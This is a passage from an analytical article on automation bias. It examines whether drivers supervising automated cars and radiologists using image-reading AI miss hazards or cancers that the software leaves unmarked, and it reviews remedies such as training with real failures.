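The researchers also defined success generously. A takeover counted if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, as if the driver had avoided the hazard. On average, drivers had only 1.1 seconds left when they took over. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, and at that speed it covers 12 metres in just under 0.9 seconds. Some of the drivers counted as successful would probably have hit the hazard unless they steered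 around it.

Takeovers outside the event windows counted as errors, but the reported performance measures do not include them, so nobody can tell whether a display helped drivers recognise real failures or just made them quicker to brake for anything.

### Awareness without a clear gain

The type of display had no significant effect on whether drivers took over once the analysis controlled for how aware they said they had been. Darkness cut the odds of a takeover by a factor of about 15, so if 95% of drivers took over by day, about 56% would do so at night. Drivers also took over about a second earlier for visible hazards than for hidden ones.

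Boxes did raise awareness as drivers rated it themselves, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale compared with no display. Drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to have taken over. Wang and colleagues combined these two links in a path analysis, which splits the effect of a display into a part that passes through awareness and a direct part. For boxes, the first part is the effect of boxes on awareness multiplied by the effect of awareness on takeovers:

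0.840 × 0.512 ≈ 0.43

The table shows both parts for each display, with their sum. All the values are on the model's own scale, compared with no display.

| Display | Effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

If 80% of drivers took over without a display, a gain of 0.44 would raise that to roughly 90%. But the direct effect of boxes could plausibly be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.70, so the sum is very uncertain. For the planned path, the apparent benefit through awareness and the direct effect almost cancel.

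The effects through awareness were statistically significant for all three displays, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays work mainly by making drivers more aware. This is hard to accept because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when those who had just failed to react to a pedestrian had good reason to give themselves a low score. Reacting successfully could therefore have raised the ratings, rather than greater awareness having improved the reactions, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers. In the Macquarie University study, drivers using automation felt more aware than manual drivers but reacted later.

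The researchers also recorded brain activity, which does not depend on drivers' judgement of their own awareness. Higher awareness ratings were associated with weaker alpha waves over the parietal region, towards the back of the head, a pattern that usually accompanies visual attention. This suggests the ratings were not purely hindsight, although that analysis explained only about 5% of the variation.

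The experiment had 12 drivers per display, too few to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. The researchers calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. Even if all 72 failures for each display had been independent, the margin of error for the difference between two takeover rates would have been about 12 percentage points either way.

Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes, possibly because the display was too crowded. In principle, though, showing both should make a miss easiest to spot, because the path would run through a pedestrian who has no box.

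### Trust in a failing car

Displays that included the planned path raised trust, even though drivers rated their trust after events in which the car had failed. Ratings ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged 46. Compared with drivers who had no display, those shown only the path rated their trust about 16 points higher, and those shown both path and boxes rated it about 21 points higher. Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly.

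A driver who can see what the car is about to do may report high trust because he expects to catch its mistakes, or because he expects the car to deal with the hazard. The second expectation was associated with crashes on the test track. However, the path groups did not take over significantly less often, so the experiment does not show that their extra trust did any harm.

### Drivers who knew a failure was coming

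The takeover rate probably overstates how well drivers would do on the road. Every driver in the experiment by Wang and colleagues first completed a practice drive with a silent failure, to learn how to take over and what the display looked like. Six more failures followed, at most about five minutes apart. After each one, the simulator stopped and the driver answered ten questions about their awareness of the situation.

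By the second or third failure, a driver would have had good reason to expect another. Pilots and drivers in other experiments generally did better after their first surprise. Someone whose car had never missed a pedestrian in two years would be much less prepared.

The practice may also have favoured the boxes. Drivers had seen a failure on their own display before the test began, so they could learn what a missing box looked like. The prediction that boxes reassure people concerns a driver who has watched them appear in the right place thousands of times, and nobody in this experiment had. The experiment was therefore a better test of whether trained drivers can treat a missing box as a warning than of whether the boxes make ordinary drivers less watchful.

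Wang and colleagues varied the order of the six events, so comparing only the first failure each driver met would better approximate how drivers respond to a surprise. That comparison would include only 12 events per display, and the drivers would still have experienced the practice failure beforehand.

### One missed object after twenty minutes

In an experiment in a Toyota driving simulator, the car failed to detect a single object after about 20 minutes of automated driving. The participants were all company employees, and the researchers had told them to watch the road and take over if necessary. All the drivers had a head-up display that showed a yellow triangle about eight seconds before the car would reach an obstacle it had detected. For one group, three markers also showed continuously where the car would be one, two and three seconds later. The other group saw an arrow only when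 the car planned to change course.

When the car failed to detect the object, no triangle appeared for either group. Nineteen of the 21 drivers with continuous markers avoided the object (90%), compared with 13 of the 23 with the occasional arrow (57%). Drivers with the markers also took hold of the wheel earlier, 4.0 seconds before they would have hit the object, compared with 2.2 seconds for the other group.

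The missing triangle was evidently not enough to warn 10 of the 23 drivers in the arrow group, even though they had already seen the car detect and avoid another object and so had some idea of what the display should do. The markers showed the car continuing straight towards the object, which gave drivers something visible to compare with the road. This is easier to notice than a missing triangle, as the pigeon experiments would suggest.

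The experiment shows that two displays that omit the same obstacle can lead to very different results. Every driver had one of the two displays, so the experiment can't show whether the arrow group did better or worse than drivers with no display.

### Boxes on everyone, and a path through them

In an online experiment in Australia, 394 drivers each looked at six photographs of traffic and decided for each one whether a human needed to intervene. The car's planned path was drawn on the road in green if the car would maintain its speed or accelerate, yellow if it would cruise, and red if it would brake. In half the conditions, there was also a blue box around each road user the car had recognised.

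Participants were right 87% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. That figure covers 3,151 answers, but 394 people judging six photographs would have given only 2,364. With the two practice photographs, they would have given 3,152, so the total probably includes the practice answers. If all the practice answers were correct, the rate for the other six photographs would be about 83%. Participants also made more mistakes when the planned path was unsafe, so they missed the need to intervene more often than the overall error rate suggests.

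The boxes marking what the car had detected made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. They also left trust almost unchanged, at 3.87 on a seven-point scale with boxes and 3.84 without. But they could hardly have helped, because the same boxes appeared whether the planned path was safe or not. In the dangerous photographs, the car had recognised the other road users but planned a path that would hit one of them. Because that is a failure of planning, the results can't show whether people notice that a box is missing.

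The path result is more informative, but it shows only that people can read a path when asked to. The researchers explained the colours, showed examples of safe and unsafe plans, and then asked about each picture. People took almost five seconds on average to answer when the path was unsafe. A driver has to remember to check the path without being asked, and may have less time.

Overlays have also helped in a simulator. *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022) reports an experiment in which 52 people supervised a partially automated car in a city. The car's speed control and steering each malfunctioned once without warning. People with an augmented-reality display took over sooner and crashed less often than those with an ordinary one, although there were many crashes in both groups.

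They also trusted the system more, so higher trust does not have to mean worse supervision. The information a display gives drivers may more than make up for any loss of caution. However, both displays in the comparison were complete, so it does not isolate the effect of one missing mark.

### A display that never missed anything

Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, examined remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps a driverless car that has stopped because it can't handle a situation. In an online study run by the German Aerospace Center, 114 people took this role and watched seven videos from the car's front camera. One group saw boxes around detected vehicles and pedestrians, another saw the detected objects coloured in, a third saw both, and a fourth saw plain video.

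The markings had no significant effect on how well people thought they understood the car, how aware they felt, or how much they trusted it. Average trust in the four groups ranged from 3.14 to 3.23 on a five-point scale. Brandt and colleagues suggest that the situations may have seemed too ordinary for anyone to need the markings.

The type of display had a weak overall effect on complacency, as measured by a questionnaire about attitudes to monitoring automation, but no two groups differed significantly. According to the paper's discussion, complacency was lowest without boxes. In the table of results, however, it was lowest with boxes (2.75), followed by plain video (2.82) and coloured objects (3.14). If the table is right, boxes did not make people more complacent.

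The effect may not be real. The paper gives a p-value of 0.042, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about 4% of the time. A standard test calculated from the averages in the table gives about 8%, above the usual 5% limit. The table includes only 109 of the 114 participants, which may explain the discrepancy.

This study could not test errors of omission because the displays showed perfect detection, so participants never had a missing mark to notice. Participants also only watched and filled in questionnaires, so the complacency scores measure how they felt about monitoring rather than how much they monitored.

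Brandt and colleagues do identify a practical problem with boxes. When several pedestrians stand inside one box, a viewer can't tell whether the system has detected all of them or only one. A missed cyclist could also appear inside the box around a van, and nothing would show the driver that the system had missed them. Colouring in each detected object would make the missed cyclist easier to pick out, but the experiment did not test this.

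### Where the marks draw attention

The evidence that marks draw attention away from unmarked objects, as Yeh and Wickens found with military targets, is less direct for cars.

Goodge (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Augmented Reality Cues During Non-Driving Related Tasks*, tested whether drivers could predict what would happen next on the road while doing another task in augmented reality. He found evidence of inattentional blindness when a moving augmented-reality display included cues meant to direct attention. Drivers could look at the road while their attention was elsewhere, so Goodge warns against relying on gaze direction alone to measure attention with such displays. The other task also competed for attention, so it is hard to know how much of the blindness the cues caused. More noticeable cues to a hazard's position improved distracted drivers' awareness of the road.

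*Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examined how boxes affect drivers' awareness of the objects inside them. Twenty drivers supervised a simulated car that stopped at city junctions, with about five other road users in light traffic and ten in dense traffic. At some junctions, boxes appeared around the people and vehicles that might cross the car's path. A second later, the simulation froze, the road users vanished, and the driver had to say where they had been. This measures what drivers took in, which a rating does not.

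Drivers were right about 60% of the boxed objects and 52% of the same kinds of objects without boxes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boxes had larger effects in particular situations, both good and bad. In light traffic, a box made drivers much more aware of a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, who was otherwise easy to overlook. In dense traffic, boxes made drivers less aware of the cars in the centre of their view.

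The benefit for the pedestrian is well supported. The harm in dense traffic is less certain, because the researchers tested eight objects at two traffic levels, and one or two of the 16 comparisons may look significant by chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the central cars were already conspicuous, so the boxes added work without adding information. The boxes did not significantly change how long drivers looked at those cars. Across all objects, looking time explained only about 1% of the variation in whether drivers knew where an object had been.

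Drivers named every place where they thought a pedestrian or vehicle had been, but the researchers analysed only the answers about objects that might cross the car's path. They always boxed either all of these objects or none of them, so the results do not show whether a box around one pedestrian makes a driver overlook another without a box. A driver would face that mix of boxed and unboxed pedestrians if a detector missed someone in a crowd.

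Gao and colleagues recommend marking only the objects that drivers tend to overlook. This would reduce clutter in dense traffic, but drivers could then infer little from a missing box. A driver who saw an unmarked car ahead would have to guess whether the detector had missed it or the software had left it unmarked because it was obvious.

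## Do doctors miss what image-reading software leaves unmarked?

Doctors missed more of the cancers that software left unmarked in the most direct recent test, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten experienced readers looked for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without AI software. Of the cancers the software failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the software. Software can still raise the total number of cancers doctors find if it marks enough of the ones they would have missed.

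Medical images allow a comparison that is hard to make on a road. A radiologist can read the same image twice, once with the software's marks and once without. A biopsy or several years of follow-up shows whether the patient had cancer. Researchers can then take the cancers the software missed and count how many the radiologist found in each reading. A mammogram can also have a mark on a harmless spot and none on a nearby cancer, a combination that Gao and colleagues did not test with drivers.

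Image-reading software puts its marks on the image, just as a windscreen overlay puts them over the road, so a radiologist who looks at the marks has the evidence in view. The image stays still, so a late reaction cannot explain a miss.

### The older software

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of software, marks suspicious areas on an image. In its summary of past research, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that incorrect CAD marks made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that this also happened with cancers CAD had left unmarked, and Zheng and colleagues found that software with low sensitivity made readers worse at finding what it had not marked. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) recorded eye movements and found that people searched less of an image when they had CAD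 marks. Kunar and colleagues (2017) found that people still relied too much on the marks when cancers were rare, as they are in screening.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) found that CAD did not improve sensitivity in everyday practice. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the United States had already approved and widely adopted CAD when studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. The lack of overall improvement does not prove that readers made errors of omission. They may have found more of the marked cancers but missed more of the unmarked ones, or the marks may have had very little effect on either.

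### Fourteen unmarked cancers

The ten readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues worked for the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system, which scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more. The researchers chose the mammograms to include many of the system's failures. The set contained 14 cancers the system had not marked and 14 healthy cases it had marked, along with 26 cancers it had marked and 6 healthy cases it had left unmarked.

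Readers found a median of 71% of the 14 unmarked cancers (10) in the first round and 39% (five or six) in the second, so their miss rate rose from 29% to 61%. If nothing else changed between rounds, the software caused about half of the misses in the second (32 of every 61). The corresponding share in Skitka's student experiment was 93%.

All ten readers probably did worse. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002 for the drop in performance, from a signed-rank test. With ten people, that test can give such a low value only if everyone changed in the same direction.

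### Was it the missing marks?

All the readers worked without AI first, so something other than the software could have changed between the rounds. If they remembered a cancer from the first round, they would have found it more easily in the second, and the true loss would be larger than measured. But they might also have become less willing to recall women for further tests.

The healthy cases give some reason to suspect that readers applied a stricter threshold for recalling anyone when they used the software. In the 14 healthy cases with false marks, readers recalled about 79% of the women when the images were shown without the marks and about 61% when the marks were shown (specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%). A stricter threshold would explain both this drop in recalls and the loss of unmarked cancers. The 26 marked cancers could show whether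 the cause was a stricter threshold or reliance on the marks, because only a stricter threshold would make readers miss more of those too.

The software may also have contributed to both results. AuntMinnie describes a healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with AI. The system marked three regions, scoring them 35, 35 and 10. A reader could have found a score of 35 fairly reassuring, or dropped a suspicion about another area because the system had not marked it. Dropping such a suspicion is correct if the area is healthy, but it is an error of omission if the area contains a cancer.

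*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an editorial by the radiologist Clauser, who contrasted the readers' good judgement about false marks with their automation bias when marks were missing. If readers were giving up their own suspicions in both cases, the same behaviour led to opposite results.

### What the eye movements show

On the unmarked cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall, interpret the lower rate as reduced search effort that led to undetected cancers.

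Fixations fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by nearly half. Such a small drop could explain the missed cancers if most of the lost fixations would have landed on the cancer. But missing a cancer, for whatever reason, could also have reduced fixations, because readers who notice something suspicious usually stop to examine it. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether readers' eyes reached the cancer at all before they decided the image was normal.

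In another eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms looked longer at the areas containing lesions when they had AI (Hall, 2025). Their total reading time did not differ, so they presumably spent less time on the rest of the image. Their overall sensitivity did not differ either, so in that set of images, any losses in the areas they looked at less did not outweigh the gains.

As with the drawn scenes, Taib and colleagues' readers may have missed a cancer because they believed an unmarked area was healthy or because a mark elsewhere took their attention. The researchers counted a cancer as missed by the AI when it failed to highlight the correct area, so some of these mammograms may have had marks in the wrong place. Comparing mammograms that had misplaced marks with completely unmarked ones would help to separate the two explanations.

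The 39% figure is a poor estimate for real clinics. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test (a sensitivity of 65%), and readers who noticed how often it failed may have relied on it less than they would in practice. Two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, compared with well under 1% in screening, and people miss more cancers when cancer is rare, even without software. The readers were also new to AI, and the study tested only one company's product.

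### When a colleague leaves a cancer unmarked

Readers may also assume that areas a human colleague left unmarked are clear. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second reader for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Boxes on each mammogram showed what the first reader had found, and the second reader could keep, remove or add boxes. The first reader was either AI software or one of five radiologists, assigned at random.

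The first reader missed the cancer in 52 readings. The second reader found it in 20 of these (38%) and missed it in 32. These figures don't show how many of the 32 were errors of omission, because the second readers never read the same images without the first reader's boxes. They might have missed many of these cancers anyway. The cancers the AI missed were smaller, at about 10 millimetres across compared with 16 for all the cancers.

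When the AI read first, second readers raised sensitivity by less than two percentage points, from 83.6% to 85.2%. They raised it by about six points, from 84.3% to 90.7%, when the first reader was a colleague.

The second readers may have been more inclined to trust a blank area when the first reader was the AI rather than a person. But the AI missed the same cancers for all of them, and these may simply have been hard to see, whereas human first readers sometimes overlook a cancer that another radiologist would easily spot.

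Sossavi and colleagues also found that, for a given kind of first-reader error, second readers were about twice as likely to correct the AI as to correct a colleague. Most of this difference came from second readers removing the AI's false marks. They were less compliant with the AI, in the sense used earlier for alarms, but this did not make them better at finding what it had left unmarked.

### Wrong suggestions

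The best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography tested whether radiologists follow wrong suggestions, not whether they miss what software leaves unmarked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

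These are errors of commission. The results show that radiologists can follow bad advice, but not how thoroughly they search an image the software has left unmarked.

Experience may also protect doctors better against a wrong mark than against a missing one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases as unremarkable without false marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Taib's readers were experienced too, yet they missed many more unmarked cancers with AI than without it. The two studies examined different organs with different kinds of scan, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the 1998 result on errors of omission by experienced pilots.

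Software can also explicitly label an image normal, which gives the doctor a claim to check but no particular spot to examine. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) relay a report that automation bias is strongest with this kind of advice.

### "AI omission trust"

In *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, Karraz and Shahin (2026) introduce the term "AI omission trust". It means taking the absence of an alert, or a low-risk result, as evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses disease. They derived this theoretical construct from a review of published work, collected no data of their own, and state that nobody has yet validated it.

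The more a doctor trusts a detector's sensitivity, the more an unmarked image suggests that nothing is there. A doctor under time pressure also has a reason to accept a clean result and stop searching. If the patient turns out to have the disease, the record will show a doctor's oversight with "no AI fingerprint", because the system produced no alert.

The first idea describes sound reasoning as well as error. People should be more reassured when a more sensitive detector marks nothing, according to the formula for the chance of a hazard behind an empty display. A doctor errs only by being more reassured than the detector's miss rate justifies, so a test of omission trust has to measure that excess.

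Karraz and Shahin distinguish their concept from automation bias by limiting the older term to recommendations the system makes. Aviation researchers have used the term more broadly since the 1990s, and Skitka's student experiment already covered missing messages. The new name may still be useful if it separates a false inference from other causes of the same error, such as a mark elsewhere that takes up the doctor's attention.

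The main example is a hospital whose AI detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When the AI flags an image, the radiologist must record an independent opinion before seeing what it found. This rule does not apply when the AI flags nothing, so a nodule among the missed 5% gets less scrutiny. This weakness comes from applying the rule only to flagged images. A hospital could instead require an independent opinion on every image.

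They also overstate how hard the harm must be to detect. A hospital can store the software's result for every image, including images it left unmarked, and check that result when a cancer appears later. But the stored result would not show whether the doctor would have found the cancer without the software.

Karraz and Shahin call for research on how to measure omission trust, whether it is separable from automation bias, and whether it predicts errors in different clinical settings. One experiment could give two groups of radiologists the same unmarked images, telling one group that the software misses 2% of cancers and the other that it misses 20%. If reassurance does not depend on the miss rate, both groups will search equally little. If the second group searches more and finds more, they are treating the absence of marks as evidence and weighing it at least roughly as they should. The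 people in the simulated combat task adjusted to what researchers told them about an aid's reliability, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the idea.

In another experiment, researchers could show radiologists the same unmarked images and tell them either that the software had found nothing or that it had not been running. If radiologists found fewer cancers when told the software had found nothing, the cause would have to be what they inferred from that message, because there would be no marks to distract them.

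### When the gain exceeds the loss

None of this means that doctors find fewer cancers overall with software. Let s be the software's sensitivity, g the increase in the share of marked cancers that a doctor finds, and l the decrease in the share of unmarked cancers. The change in the share of all cancers found is:

s × g − (1 − s) × l

The doctor finds more cancers in total whenever s is greater than l/(g + l).

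Suppose there are 100 cancers and using the software reduces detection of unmarked ones by 32 percentage points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. The 65% sensitivity in the second row of the table is that of the AI in their test. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Cancers the software marks | Increase in detection of marked cancers | Cancers gained | Cancers lost | Net change |
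|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 points | 9.0 | 3.2 | +5.8 |
| 65 | 10 points | 6.5 | 11.2 | −4.7 |
| 90 | 3 points | 2.7 | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| 95 | 3 points | 2.9 | 1.6 | +1.3 |

To do more good than harm, the software needs a sensitivity above 76% if it raises doctors' detection of marked cancers by 10 points, and above 91% if it raises it by 3. Good software may therefore not help a doctor who would have found nearly all of the marked cancers anyway. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents by 4.7 points and that of senior residents by 8.7. For consultants, the rise was 2.0 points, which could easily be due to chance.

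Even a net gain leaves some patients worse off. In the first row of the table, doctors using the software find about six more cancers in every hundred, but they are much less likely to find the ones it misses.

Data on broken bones show how large both effects could be. In one group of patients in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, the AI found fractures in 63 cases that the radiologist had missed, and the radiologist found 71 fractures that the AI had not flagged. If a radiologist using this software accepted all 63 but missed 45% of the 71, the same proportional loss as in the mammography study, the gain would be 63 and the loss about 32. If the radiologist also rejected half of the AI's 63 correct marks, the gain would fall to about 32, and the total number found would be about the same as without the software.

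### Measured totals

Readers in several recent studies found more with software. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, readers' sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%. The AI left only 5.9% of the strokes unmarked, so even a reader who ignored every unmarked area could not have lost more than 5.9 points of sensitivity. The AI also made many false marks, and its specificity was only 50%. The readers rejected most of these marks, and their own specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0%.

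In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI reduced the average number of fractures that inexperienced doctors missed from 129 to 100. It led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%. The 1.5% includes patients in whom they wrongly accepted a fracture, so the share who lost a correct diagnosis because the software left a fracture unmarked must be smaller.

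Other studies found no clear increase in missed cases. In *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, three radiologists looking for small breast cancers had a sensitivity of 89.5% without AI and 86.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, radiologists looked for a type of bowel obstruction on children's X-rays. They detected 49.7% of cases without AI and 47.6% with it, while the AI alone detected 81.7%. Their specificity rose by 16 points with AI, so the software mainly helped them clear healthy children. They must have rejected many of its correct detections, and those misses were not errors of omission because the software had flagged the cases.

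The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. If software made radiologists overlook many cancers they would otherwise have found, some of those should later be counted as interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The result is compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it rules out a large increase but not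 a small one.

Sensitivity in the trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. These figures are the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

The denominators include about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.8 in the other group, although two large random groups should have had nearly the same number. Most of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore not have appeared before the next screening if AI had not been used. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers found, so the higher sensitivity does not by itself show how many women benefited.

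MASAI changed the number of radiologists as well as adding marks. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. The trial therefore cannot show how many unmarked cancers radiologists missed because of the software, although the arrangement as a whole found more cancers than two radiologists working without AI. The same review reports increases outside the trial, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings in a German study and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark.

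Software has produced similar gains in colonoscopy. It analyzes the video from inside the bowel and marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a trial of 685 patients described by Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not.

A later study in Poland raises a problem for comparisons of this kind. It examined only colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before their clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The timing wasn't randomized, so differences in the patients or the season could explain the drop. But if using the software had weakened the doctors' own searching, a new comparison of the same doctors with and without it would overstate its benefit, because their unaided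 results would already include the loss.

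## What reduces errors of omission?

The clearest success comes from a small experiment in which some people experienced silent failures during training. Only 18% of them missed the next failure, compared with 80% of people who had only received a warning. In another experiment, reminders to check, a second crew member and lessons about automation bias made no measurable difference to omissions. For many other remedies, researchers have measured trust, gaze or errors of commission, which can all improve while omissions stay the same.

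### A second person, a reminder and a lesson

Skitka found that students with an aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, and then looked for ways to reduce these misses. In her second experiment, 144 students did the same simulated flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

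The crews also had different training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias, including what errors of omission and commission are and how to prevent them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

The second person, the training and the prompt did not significantly change the number of omissions. Crews taught about automation bias made fewer errors of commission, averaging 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.31 for crews who had to verify and 3.84 for those with ordinary training. That result is less secure than it looks, because the reported test statistic is 12.80 but the averages and their spread imply about 3.8. At that value, only the difference between 2.59 and 3.84 is clearly too large to be chance.

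The "Verify" prompt could not have prevented an omission, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. When the aid missed a needle in the red zone, it sent no message, so no prompt appeared. The rule that crews must verify instructions didn't apply then either, so a student could have obeyed both perfectly and still missed all six events that the aid missed. To help with omissions, a reminder would have to come at times unrelated to the aid's messages, such as once a minute, which Skitka did not test.

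The lesson's failure is more troubling because the lesson did cover omissions. Students were told to watch the gauges and the map even when the aid had announced nothing.

An experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit, though. With 48 crews in each group, it could reliably detect only a drop of about one omission or more from the average of 1.85. The training comparison, with 32 crews in each group, could reliably detect only a drop of about 1.3 or more. Still, the results are evidence against two people watching independently. If each person independently missed 31% of the silent events, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 out of six, and the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large. In their published account, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs and individuals were equally likely to miss these events.

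One reason may be that both members of a pair saw the same aid and could rely on it and on each other. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes when they worked in groups of three as when they worked alone. A second person who couldn't see the aid's output and had to report separately might help more, but that would take nearly as much effort as doing the work without the aid.

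### Accountability

People might search harder if they knew they would have to answer for what they missed. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, however, imposing accountability made no significant difference, although pilots who felt more accountable tended to make fewer errors.

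The researchers found that link in a later analysis rather than producing it experimentally. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so telling a less conscientious pilot that he is accountable might not change his behavior. Pilots may also have had less room to improve than students, since their job already makes them answerable for the aircraft. A driver using Level 2 automation is likewise already responsible for watching the road, and he could die if he doesn't.

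### Meeting the failure in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an aid can fail with letting them experience its failures. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An aid raised an alarm at each fault, diagnosed it and suggested a repair. To check the system themselves, the students had to click on a reading, which then stayed visible for ten seconds.

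All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. They wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter used these records to give them feedback, so that anyone who overlooked a miss would find out. For the other half, the aid caught all ten faults.

During the 100-minute test, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. These percentages fit groups of 10 and 11, but 23 students remained after the researchers excluded one, which leaves two unaccounted for. Even if both had been in the warned group and had caught the fault, 67% of that group would have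 failed to respond, still far more than 18%.

The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time the two groups were almost level, at 22.2% and 18.2%. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. But training lets people learn this lesson when nothing is at stake, whereas a driver who first learns it when the aid misses a stopped truck may be killed.

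It is less clear why the training worked. Students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for the others. But the students who caught the first miss had not checked significantly more than those who didn't, so the extra checking may be only part of the explanation. The experiment also had so few students that it could have failed to detect a real link between checking and catching the miss.

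The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. At the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment with the same simulation, Manzey and his colleagues found that students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check more when the aid was silent. The test-track drivers who hit the garbage bag after feeling their car drift out of its lane may also have learned to guard against only the kind of failure they had experienced.

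Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of each automated function. This is good advice for an alarm and a diagnosis, but a road detector can miss many kinds of object, and trainers can demonstrate only the misses they know about. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment did not test whether the lesson would last through months of reliable service. The aid also missed one training fault in five, and anyone who has just seen a device fail that often has good reason to check it, perhaps better reason than users of a very good detector will ever have.

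*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is a fair claim about warnings. For training with real failures, it holds only if "prevented" means "eliminated", since about one in five trained students still missed the fault.

### Taking the task back

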